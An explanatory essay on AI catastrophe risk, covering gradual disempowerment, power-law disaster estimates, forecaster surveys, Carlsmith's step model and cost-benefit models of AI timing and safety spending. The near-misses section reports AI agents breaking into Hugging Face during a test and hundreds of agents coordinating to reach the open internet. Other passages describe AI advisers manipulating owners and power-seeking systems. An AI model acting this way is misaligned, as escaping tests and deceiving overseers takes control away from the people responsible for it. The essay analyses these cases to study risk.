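If AI systems did what people wanted, their owners could ask them whether humanity was losing control and what to do about it. An honest adviser more capable than any human expert should be able to spot the problem early. *What failure looks like* describes a scenario in which investors still own shares and try to use their profits to influence the world, but their AI advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. That scenario depends on dishonest advisers, so it doesn't answer the argument if developers have solved intent alignment.

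A better reply, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that the whole system can drift even when each part follows its instructions. An honest adviser could warn a company that replacing its last human managers would contribute to a disaster, but it would also have to say that a competitor would replace its managers anyway and that the company would go bankrupt if it didn't follow. The company needs an agreement with its competitors more than it needs the warning. Good advisers might help negotiate one, and the remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose include better tools for forecasting and bargaining, as well as AI delegates that represent people's interests. The objection does weaken their case, because people with honest and capable advisers would understand the danger and would fail only if they couldn't coordinate.

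Owners would keep their income when wages fell, but they could still lose power, because owning the old assets doesn't ensure control of the new ones. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost its power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable, though, and the people who displaced them were human. If today's owners did keep control, humanity as a whole would keep its influence but nearly every individual would lose theirs, as in Kaczynski's story of the elite.

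A deeper objection is that people may want the change. Hanson was content with descendants who became robotic by their own choice, and someone could likewise accept a society that preferred to let machines run things. Kulveit and colleagues admit that culture shapes what people want, and that many earlier societies would have found modern Western ideas of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If our ancestors had been able to lock in their values, they might have called our way of life a whimper.

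Competition is one reason to doubt that the choices would be free, as in the example of the brain implants. Another is that people who irreversibly delegate a decision to a machine also make that choice for everyone born later. If they can take the decision back, they are still exercising control, however much they delegate. One can therefore accept any amount of voluntary change and still object to the step that makes it permanent. If reversibility is the test, a society of idle people who could dismiss their machines would not be disempowered, while one that had lost that ability would be, even if everyone in it was happy. Someone who values only happiness will reject this test, and no evidence about AI could settle that disagreement.

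### Telling disempowerment from ordinary change

A falling share of income for labour would be a warning sign, but it could also come from ordinary changes in technology or from weaker unions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and other capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch machines produce. In politics, they suggest looking at the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them, and at the role of AI in lobbying, courts and security forces.

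Most of these figures would also rise in a healthy society that used a lot of AI. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish useful assistance from a harmful loss of influence as an open research question. A better sign would be a change in how institutions respond to people. In ordinary economic change, workers who lose their jobs can still vote out a government, so politicians who want to stay in office do something for them. The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that this response will weaken as governments depend less on human work and taxes. Researchers could test this by comparing countries or regions that automate at different speeds and checking whether policy still follows what most citizens say they want. If a state drew most of its revenue from machines for decades and its voters could still change its policies, that would count against the theory.

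Reversals would also be evidence of whether people are still in control. A hospital or ministry that could drop an AI system it disliked and return to human staff within a few months would still be in control. Control would already be largely formal if nobody remembered how to do the work, or if competitors would ruin any firm that tried to switch back.

Christiano's point about measurement also applies to these measures. A company that had to show human control could have a manager approve every decision without reading it. If a manager accepts all 10,000 recommendations in a year, either the system is excellent or the manager has stopped checking. An inspector could find out which by slipping in a few bad recommendations and seeing whether the manager rejected them.

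*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate dangers, but AI developers don't usually test for the gradual kind. Leading developers typically assess whether their models could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could cause a sudden loss of control. Those tests examine one model at a time. A model could pass all of them and still contribute to gradual disempowerment, because the harm would come from the combined effect of many systems that each follow instructions.

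The 2026 employment data can't confirm or refute the theory, because they describe an economy that still runs mainly on human work. The theory is about what happens to people's influence once the economy no longer depends on their work, and so far only the oil states come close to that.

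## How the odds of a rare catastrophe are estimated

There is even less evidence about the worst sudden catastrophes than about gradual disempowerment, because nobody would have survived to record one. Finney was right to demand odds from Joy, but there are no past human extinctions to count, and Leslie's figure relied heavily on the doomsday argument. To get better estimates, people have extrapolated from the trends in smaller disasters, asked experts, or broken a catastrophe into steps and multiplied the steps' probabilities.

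### Extending the trend from smaller disasters

Wars, floods and earthquakes happen often enough to count, and for many kinds of disaster the frequency falls in a regular way as the size grows. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, described this pattern with a *power law*:

*P*(deaths > *x*) = *k* × *x*^−*a*

The left side is the chance that, within a given period, a disaster kills more than *x* people. The constant *k* reflects how common that kind of disaster is, and the *tail exponent* *a* determines how fast the probability falls as the death toll rises.

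If *a* is 0.5, a disaster ten times larger is about 0.32 times as likely. Since it also kills ten times as many people, the larger disasters account for about three times as many expected deaths. If *a* is 1.5, a disaster ten times larger is only about 0.03 times as likely, and the larger disasters account for about a third as many expected deaths. If the exponent is 1, the larger and smaller disasters account for the same number of expected deaths.

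Hanson collected exponents for deaths from published studies. The last column shows what each implies for expected deaths when disasters become ten times larger.

| Disaster | Tail exponent | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | × 0.4 |
| Floods | 1.35 | × 0.45 |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | × 2.6 |
| Wars | 0.41 | × 3.9 |
| Earthquakes | 0.41 | × 3.9 |
| Whooping cough and measles | 0.26 | × 5.5 |

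If these patterns hold for the largest wars, most expected deaths from war come from wars that would kill a large fraction of humanity. Hanson concluded that anyone willing to spend money to prevent small wars should be willing to spend far more to prevent the largest. He added that large wars often grow out of small ones, so preventing small wars may be the best way to prevent large ones.

The data don't include any disaster that killed most people, so someone has to guess what happens at the end of the curve. Hanson tried two assumptions, using roughly the power law for war deaths. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a strong enough disaster kills everybody, and the chance of extinction is about one in a thousand per year, or nearly 10 percent per century. But people differ in how far they live from the danger, how much food they have stored and how healthy they are. Hanson represented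 these differences with a softer limit:

1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

*T* is the world's population, *S* is the death toll that the power law alone would give, and *D* is the number who actually die. Half of humanity dies when *S* equals the world's population, and 90 percent die when *S* is nine times the population. For fewer than 100 out of eight billion people to survive, *S* would have to be about 80 million times the population. Hanson assumed that a group smaller than 100 would die out, and under the softer limit he put the chance of this at about one in 500,000 per year.

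The two estimates use the same data on wars but differ by a factor of 500. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* gives some support to the softer limit. It judges that extinction would still be fairly unlikely after a catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people and left about 800,000 alive. But that reasoning suits disasters that strike and then end. Remote villages and stores of food would be less useful against gray goo or a machine that searched for survivors.

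New technology poses a further problem because it may change the exponent. With terrorism's exponent of 1.4, an attack that kills a thousand times as many people is about 16,000 times less likely. With the exponent of war, it would be only about 17 times less likely. Joy's fear that a single person could cause mass destruction amounts to a prediction that the figure for terrorism will fall from 16,000 towards 17. Records of attacks with guns and bombs cannot show whether it will. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* notes that AI, like the engineered plague Joy feared, can copy itself.

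A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, similarly objected that a nuclear war is unlikely to stay small once it begins, so the sizes of past wars are a poor guide to the sizes of nuclear ones. Technology could also make large disasters rarer, for example by speeding up vaccine development. Hanson acknowledged that the exponents are known to apply only within the range of the data, and that researchers disagree about whether a power law is the right curve.

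### Asking experts

When the past is a poor guide, researchers can ask people who have studied the danger or who are good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers offered money for explanations that persuaded others.

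Because the organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in 2022, they rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting what the other participants would say. This gave participants a reason to take the questions seriously, but they could predict each other's answers well even if all those answers were wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and it counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent.

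In percentage points, the gap between experts and superforecasters was wider for AI than for any other danger. But as a ratio, it was about as wide for nuclear war, where experts gave a 0.55 percent chance of extinction and superforecasters 0.074 percent. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear weapons. This suggests that the two groups differed partly in how fragile they thought humanity was, not only in what they knew about AI.

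The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions because forecasts about 2100 would not be proved wrong soon enough to embarrass them. Some participants blamed the format. They wrote to mostly anonymous teammates in comment threads, often waited a long time for answers, and received many hasty explanations.

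The institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people and gave them more time to work out why they disagreed, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned participants gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. The group looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. Even the best question would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point.

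The same people were much closer on a broader question, the chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years through extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement over this century therefore seems to be about how soon harm would come and what form it would take.

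### Checking the forecasters

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's short-range forecasts with results on 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. An AI system achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent.

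The experts may have been closer than the superforecasters on AI partly because they expected faster change in general, which would make their accuracy a weaker reason to trust them about AI. They also expected more progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, but progress there was slower than either group had forecast. Experts predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

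Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who did well on these questions didn't consistently give either high or low estimates of long-range danger. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule is a poor guide to extinction risk because it would be correct every year until an extinction happened.

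### The newer surveys

Surveys reach more people than a tournament but get less thought from each. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, received answers from about 10 percent and analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier.

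According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its continuing expert panel in the spring of 2026 about a catastrophe from any cause that killed more than 10 percent of people, and about one caused directly by AI. In September 2026, the institute also began collecting forecasts from leading AI models, as described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

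| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |
| Institute's expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
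| Four AI models | September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |

The published researchers gave a higher number than the expert panel, although extinction should be less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. The two groups consisted of different people, and the researchers' question had no deadline and included disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. A reader who treats the researchers' 10 percent as the probability of a sudden catastrophe may be counting part of the slow danger too. Readers can make the same mistake with Leslie's figure.

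The researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. The median is a poor summary of a group this divided. People worried about AI may also have been more likely to reply, although AI Impacts thought that researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented.

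The AI models' forecasts are harder to interpret. The institute reported that a model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the benchmark can score only forecasts whose outcomes become known, and the models learned about extinction from the same arguments that have not settled the question among people. Their estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

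A study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative produced much higher estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. However, a catastrophe could be far less severe than extinction, such as a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy across a civilisation. The 18 included inequality and unemployment, which stayed above 10 percent even when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, so the study covers slow dangers as well as sudden ones.

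The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of experts. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute expected tournament participants to be less susceptible, because most experts had already thought their opinions through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Even if the effect on them were a thousand times smaller, it would still change their estimates by a factor of several hundred.

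The experts' backgrounds may also have affected their estimates. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Many members of the movement regard extinction as a leading concern. People may join because they have studied the danger, or they may absorb their estimates from other members.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities make vague intuitions look like measurements. Its examples include a claim that aliens have an 80 percent chance of landing within ten years. Nobody would act on that number without asking for the evidence. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also criticizes people who "just make up a number".

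This criticism is a persuasive argument against basing a costly policy solely on a survey median, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. A government that ignores the danger is also relying on a guess, possibly one it has never stated or defended. A more useful response is to ask forecasters how they arrived at their numbers.

### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems gain power in ways their makers didn't intend. He divided the route to catastrophe into six steps, so that readers could dispute each one separately, and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened.

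| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
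| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Small changes to the steps' probabilities can change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product from about 5 to 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 percent. Two people who differ by no more than 20 points on any step could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of nearly seven. A ten-point change also matters more for an unlikely step. Raising 40 percent to 50 increases the product by a quarter, while raising 80 percent to 90 increases it by only an eighth.

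Even the estimate for the first step depends on how the question is worded. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they didn't reach 50 percent until 2098. Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 falls between the two dates, so the same group's answers could support a probability well above or well below one half.

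Recent progress in AI has made the first two steps more likely than they looked in 2022. But even if both were certain, Carlsmith's other numbers would give a probability of just under 10 percent. The tournament's organisers similarly asked some of the superforecasters to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent, while that of the corresponding AI experts rose from 2 to 6 percent. Faster progress should therefore raise both groups' estimates without making them agree, because they also disagree about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

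Breaking a danger into a long chain of steps can make it seem too unlikely. People who list ten steps and think each is 80 percent likely will get a product of about 11 percent, even if they would have said 40 percent when asked about the whole scenario. They may have forgotten that the later steps become more likely when the early ones happen. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith says he is considering a specific worry and that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways. A full estimate would have to add the other routes, including engineered plagues and the gradual disempowerment that obedient machines could cause.

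The same method can also produce a high estimate of risk. Someone could list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each an 80 percent chance, and get a 74 percent chance of disaster. Neither list is wrong in itself, but each makes the outcome it describes look unlikely. Carlsmith cautioned that his probabilities were subjective and his claims imprecise, and he later raised his overall estimate to above 10 percent.

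The method lets researchers gather evidence on a single step of the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, such as whether AI systems will know when they are in training and whether capable systems with the wrong goals will seek power. Researchers can test today's systems for such behaviour, but they can't test by experiment whether it would grow until humanity permanently lost control.

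### What near misses add

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek that September, other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and investigators found that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

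These intrusions bear mainly on the middle steps of Carlsmith's chain. They show that capable systems can do serious things nobody asked for, and that a leading developer can fail to notice. Suppose someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's numbers responds by raising the third step from 40 to 55 percent and the fourth from 65 to 85. The product rises from 5.1 to 9.2 percent. Now suppose a sceptic disagrees only with the fifth step, and puts the chance that the trouble would grow until humanity lost control at just 1 percent. The same revision raises the sceptic's estimate from 0.13 to 0.23 percent. Both estimates have risen by 80 percent, but the sceptic still thinks catastrophe is very unlikely.

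The sceptic's doubt is about the physical world, and the intrusions provide much less evidence about that. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explains that making a virus takes many delicate steps in the right order and that a single error can ruin the result. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, answers that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the work. Breaking into a company's computers doesn't show that a system could do this, but it makes it harder to assume that a system would never try.

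Some people should not revise even the middle steps of their estimate. Evidence should raise an estimate of catastrophe only if it is more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Someone who had long expected agents to break out of tests learned little when they did. Someone who blames careless testing might think the breakouts would have happened whether or not AI is on course for catastrophe. But a person who gave catastrophe a 1 percent chance, and thinks such breakouts are three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, should move to about 3 percent.

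The intrusions are better evidence about the power law's *k* than about its *a*. They suggest that small failures of control are more common than many people thought, but a few incidents without mass casualties can't show how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. The coordination among agents is the most worrying detail here, because a failure that spreads from one agent to hundreds tends to become large.

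The surveys can't yet show how much experts changed their minds after the disclosures. AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024, and the institute's panel answered in May and June 2026, before the disclosures. The AI models made their higher forecasts afterwards, but they might have given the same numbers in June. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But researchers could hold that opinion about policy whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or 50 percent.

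A near miss can also change the odds themselves. After the disclosures, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he was open to slowing development, and Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. If developers do slow down and contain their agents better, a person could reasonably have raised their estimate in August and lowered it again a year later. If developers fix only the weaknesses their agents exploited, that person would have much less reason to lower it.

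## Weighing a likely loss against an unlikely total one

People who agree on the odds of a catastrophe can still disagree about whether to work on it first. They have to compare a probable loss with a far larger but unlikely one. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

### Two programmes at the same price

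Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, each costing $1 billion. Programme A helps displaced workers. Displacement has a 50 percent chance of causing a $500 billion loss, so the expected loss is $250 billion. The programme cuts that by 2 percent, for an expected benefit of $5 billion. Programme B lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion, and the programme's expected benefit is $8 billion.

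Programme B has the higher expected benefit, even though it will almost certainly make no difference. It needs to cut the risk by only about 0.6 in a million to match Programme A. But small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. Programme A's benefit stays at $5 billion throughout this table.

| Assumption changed | Benefit of B | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8 billion | B |
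| A life is worth $10 million | $80 billion | B |
| A life is worth $500,000 | $4 billion | A |
| B cuts the risk by one in ten million | $0.8 billion | A |
| 8 billion future people count as well | $16 billion | B |
| B cuts the risk by one in ten million, and 80 billion future people count | $8.8 billion | B |

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) reports that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Most people in the world earn far less than Americans and would pay less for the same reduction in risk. The $1 million figure is a rough adjustment for that, not a judgement that their lives matter less.

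The $500 billion is debatable too. Some of what displaced workers lose goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit, so society loses less than the workers do. But a dollar matters more to someone who has just lost a job than to the average taxpayer. If it matters twice as much, Programme A's benefit doubles to $10 billion and exceeds Programme B's.

The most doubtful number is the one in a million. A government could test retraining by offering it to a randomly chosen half of a group of displaced workers and comparing them with the rest, but it could never find out whether Programme B had cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, by ten in a million or not at all. Programme B might even increase the risk, for example if research on defences against a plague showed someone how to make one. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a 0.4-in-a-million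 chance of causing it, the net benefit would be $4.8 billion, slightly less than Programme A's.

### Where speed comes in

This calculation does not itself depend on how fast the harm happens. A loss of $500 billion counts the same whether it happens over thirty years or in an afternoon. Speed matters only if it changes when the loss occurs, how long people have to prepare, or how likely their efforts are to work.

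Economists usually count a later loss as smaller than the same loss today. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a loss 50 years away counts for about 23 percent as much as one now. If the extinction that Programme B guards against were 50 years away and displacement were happening today, Programme B's benefit would fall to about $1.8 billion, less than Programme A's. If displacement were 50 years away instead, Programme A's benefit would fall to about $1.1 billion. Discounting therefore gives more weight to whichever danger comes sooner, which need not be the sudden one.

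The present value of a slow loss is a little lower because some of the loss comes late. If the $500 billion were spread evenly over the next twenty years, its present value would be about $370 billion, and Programme A's benefit would be $3.7 billion.

Discounting money makes sense if people will be richer later, because a dollar will then matter less to them. Discounting deaths is much harder to justify. At 3 percent a year, the deaths of 8 billion people 500 years from now would count about as much as 3,000 deaths today. Anyone who finds that absurd can still discount future income, and can allow for the chance that something else will prevent the disaster or cause it sooner. But they have to give up *pure time preference*, which means caring less about a harm only because it happens later.

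Warning time also affects what work on a danger can achieve. A vaccine that takes ten years to develop won't be ready for a plague that starts in five. Displacement over thirty years would leave time to try one policy, drop it and try another. This can make work on displacement more valuable, because it is more likely to succeed, but it can also reduce the value of starting this year instead of next.

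### Counting people who don't exist yet

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for treating extinction as a special kind of loss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. The survivors of the first war, 80 million out of a population of 8 billion, might rebuild civilisation, and it might then continue for a very long time. The second war would kill them too and prevent any later generations from being born.

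In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom applied similar reasoning to delays in settling space. A civilisation that spread through space could support enormous numbers of people, so every year of delay wastes a great many possible lives. But Bostrom concluded that someone who wanted the greatest total wellbeing should care far more about safety than about speed, because the future could last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades would use up hardly any of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of that future.

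If 800 billion future people count as much as people alive today, Programme B's benefit is $808 billion, and it would match Programme A even if it cut the risk by only six in a billion. By the same reasoning, governments should keep moving money from ordinary purposes to preventing extinction until hardly any useful ways to prevent it are left. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on it, and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

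Parfit's argument is a reason to prioritise preventing any loss that humanity can't reverse, whether it happens suddenly or slowly. A slow process that ended in a permanent loss of human control could be nearly as bad for future people as extinction. If helping displaced workers also reduced the chance of such a loss by one in a million, Programme A would gain almost the same enormous benefit.

### Counting only people alive now

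Many people deny that failing to create someone can be a loss. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and never being born isn't bad for anyone. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill 8 billion people, the only people counted in Programme B's original benefit of $8 billion. But deaths from ageing, which More called "serial extinction", become much more important.

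About 170,000 people die every day, while Programme B saves 8,000 lives on average. If a technology could prevent all those deaths, a project that made it available 70 minutes sooner would save just as many lives. No technology would prevent every death, but even a much weaker treatment for ageing would compete with Programme B if $1 billion could bring it forward by a day.

More than twenty years after arguing that safety matters more than speed, Bostrom examined how the choice looks to people alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI far more capable than humans, which might either kill everyone or find cures for disease and ageing. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's,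 they could expect to live about 1,400 more. When the only choice is between launching the AI now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Here *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone. The condition holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom doesn't recommend a 97 percent gamble, partly because people can usually wait. If safety research lowers the risk over time, the best delay depends on how fast it does so. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. By Bostrom's formula, people should wait about nine years if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, but less than two years if it cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately, because the small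 gain in safety wouldn't justify the deaths that would occur during the wait.

That last result depends on a simplification. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of humanity a year, because most people are far from old age. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die during a year's wait. Half of them would have survived the launch, so waiting lowers survival by about 1.25 percentage points, while research that cuts the risk by 1 percent a year raises it by only half a point. At the real death rate, waiting lowers survival by about 0.4 points, so it would be better to wait at least a year. The model therefore overstates the harm of short delays, which are the delays it most often recommends.

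Several other assumptions change the best launch date. Unless they expect life after the launch to be much better than life now, people who discount their own future at 3 percent a year should generally wait longer, because most of the extra centuries then count for little. Giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor favours an earlier launch. If an effective treatment for ageing came without superintelligence, the best date could be much later.

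Bostrom's formula also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die. Each person, not knowing whether they would be among the survivors, faces the same odds of dying in both cases. But Parfit denied that the two are equivalent, and many people who care nothing about distant generations would still find them very different.

When Bostrom introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he stressed that the paper leaves out important considerations, including the interests of future people. He suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before using it fully, but says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves. Häggström, a mathematician who has written about AI risk, still reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

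### How much risk is growth worth?

Benefits other than longer life could also justify a risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction.

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1 percent chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, so using an AI that carries this risk is worthwhile if it brings 10 percent growth. But richer people get less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. They should stop using the AI when they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption, because the risk then cancels out the benefit of the growth.

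When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* years of consumption, where *c* is consumption relative to today. That value reaches 10 when people consume 55 times as much as now, so they should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen 57 percent. People should then stop the AI after four and a half years, accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction.

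No one can observe how people would feel about consuming 55 times as much as they do now, so the choice between these curves is largely guesswork. The answer depends just as much on the odds. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, it is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, and nobody should start.

In a second model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start and then permanently faster growth. With the more cautious curve, Jones finds that people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even if AI made consumption infinite, the limit would rise only to 7.1 percent, because wellbeing has a ceiling on this curve. The limit would rise much further if AI also halved the death rate, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra consumption does. With 10 percent growth and people living for 200 years instead of 100, it would be 29 percent.

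Counting the future more heavily has opposite effects in the two cases. If AI only makes people richer, the limit on acceptable risk falls, since more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too. This result seems to differ from *Astronomical Waste* because the two compare different options. Jones's model compares using AI now with never using it, while Bostrom's argument assumes that people can wait without losing the benefits. Jones acknowledges that delay might be best while safety work is lowering the risk. Someone who believes that a safer version is possible in twenty years shouldn't accept a 90 percent risk to have AI today.

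Houlden extended the model from Jones's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) to include pauses for safety work, but an error in the code made the program miss some of the best solutions. In the corrected results, from August 2025, a pause is worthwhile in cases where it was not in the original results.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones then asked how much a country should spend on lowering the risk, assuming that AI goes ahead. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, $100,000 is nearly 6 percent of output a year. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of output in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

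The $100,000 would be a fair price only if the spending removed the whole risk. Jones's main case therefore assumes that:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

With these numbers, optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises this to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks between zero and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was low or spending would have achieved little.

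The 15.8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to come from the units in the March 2025 draft, which measures spending against a decade's income but the value of a life in single years of consumption. If both used the same unit, the first dollar of safety spending in the main case would yield about 40 cents of benefit, so the country should spend nothing.

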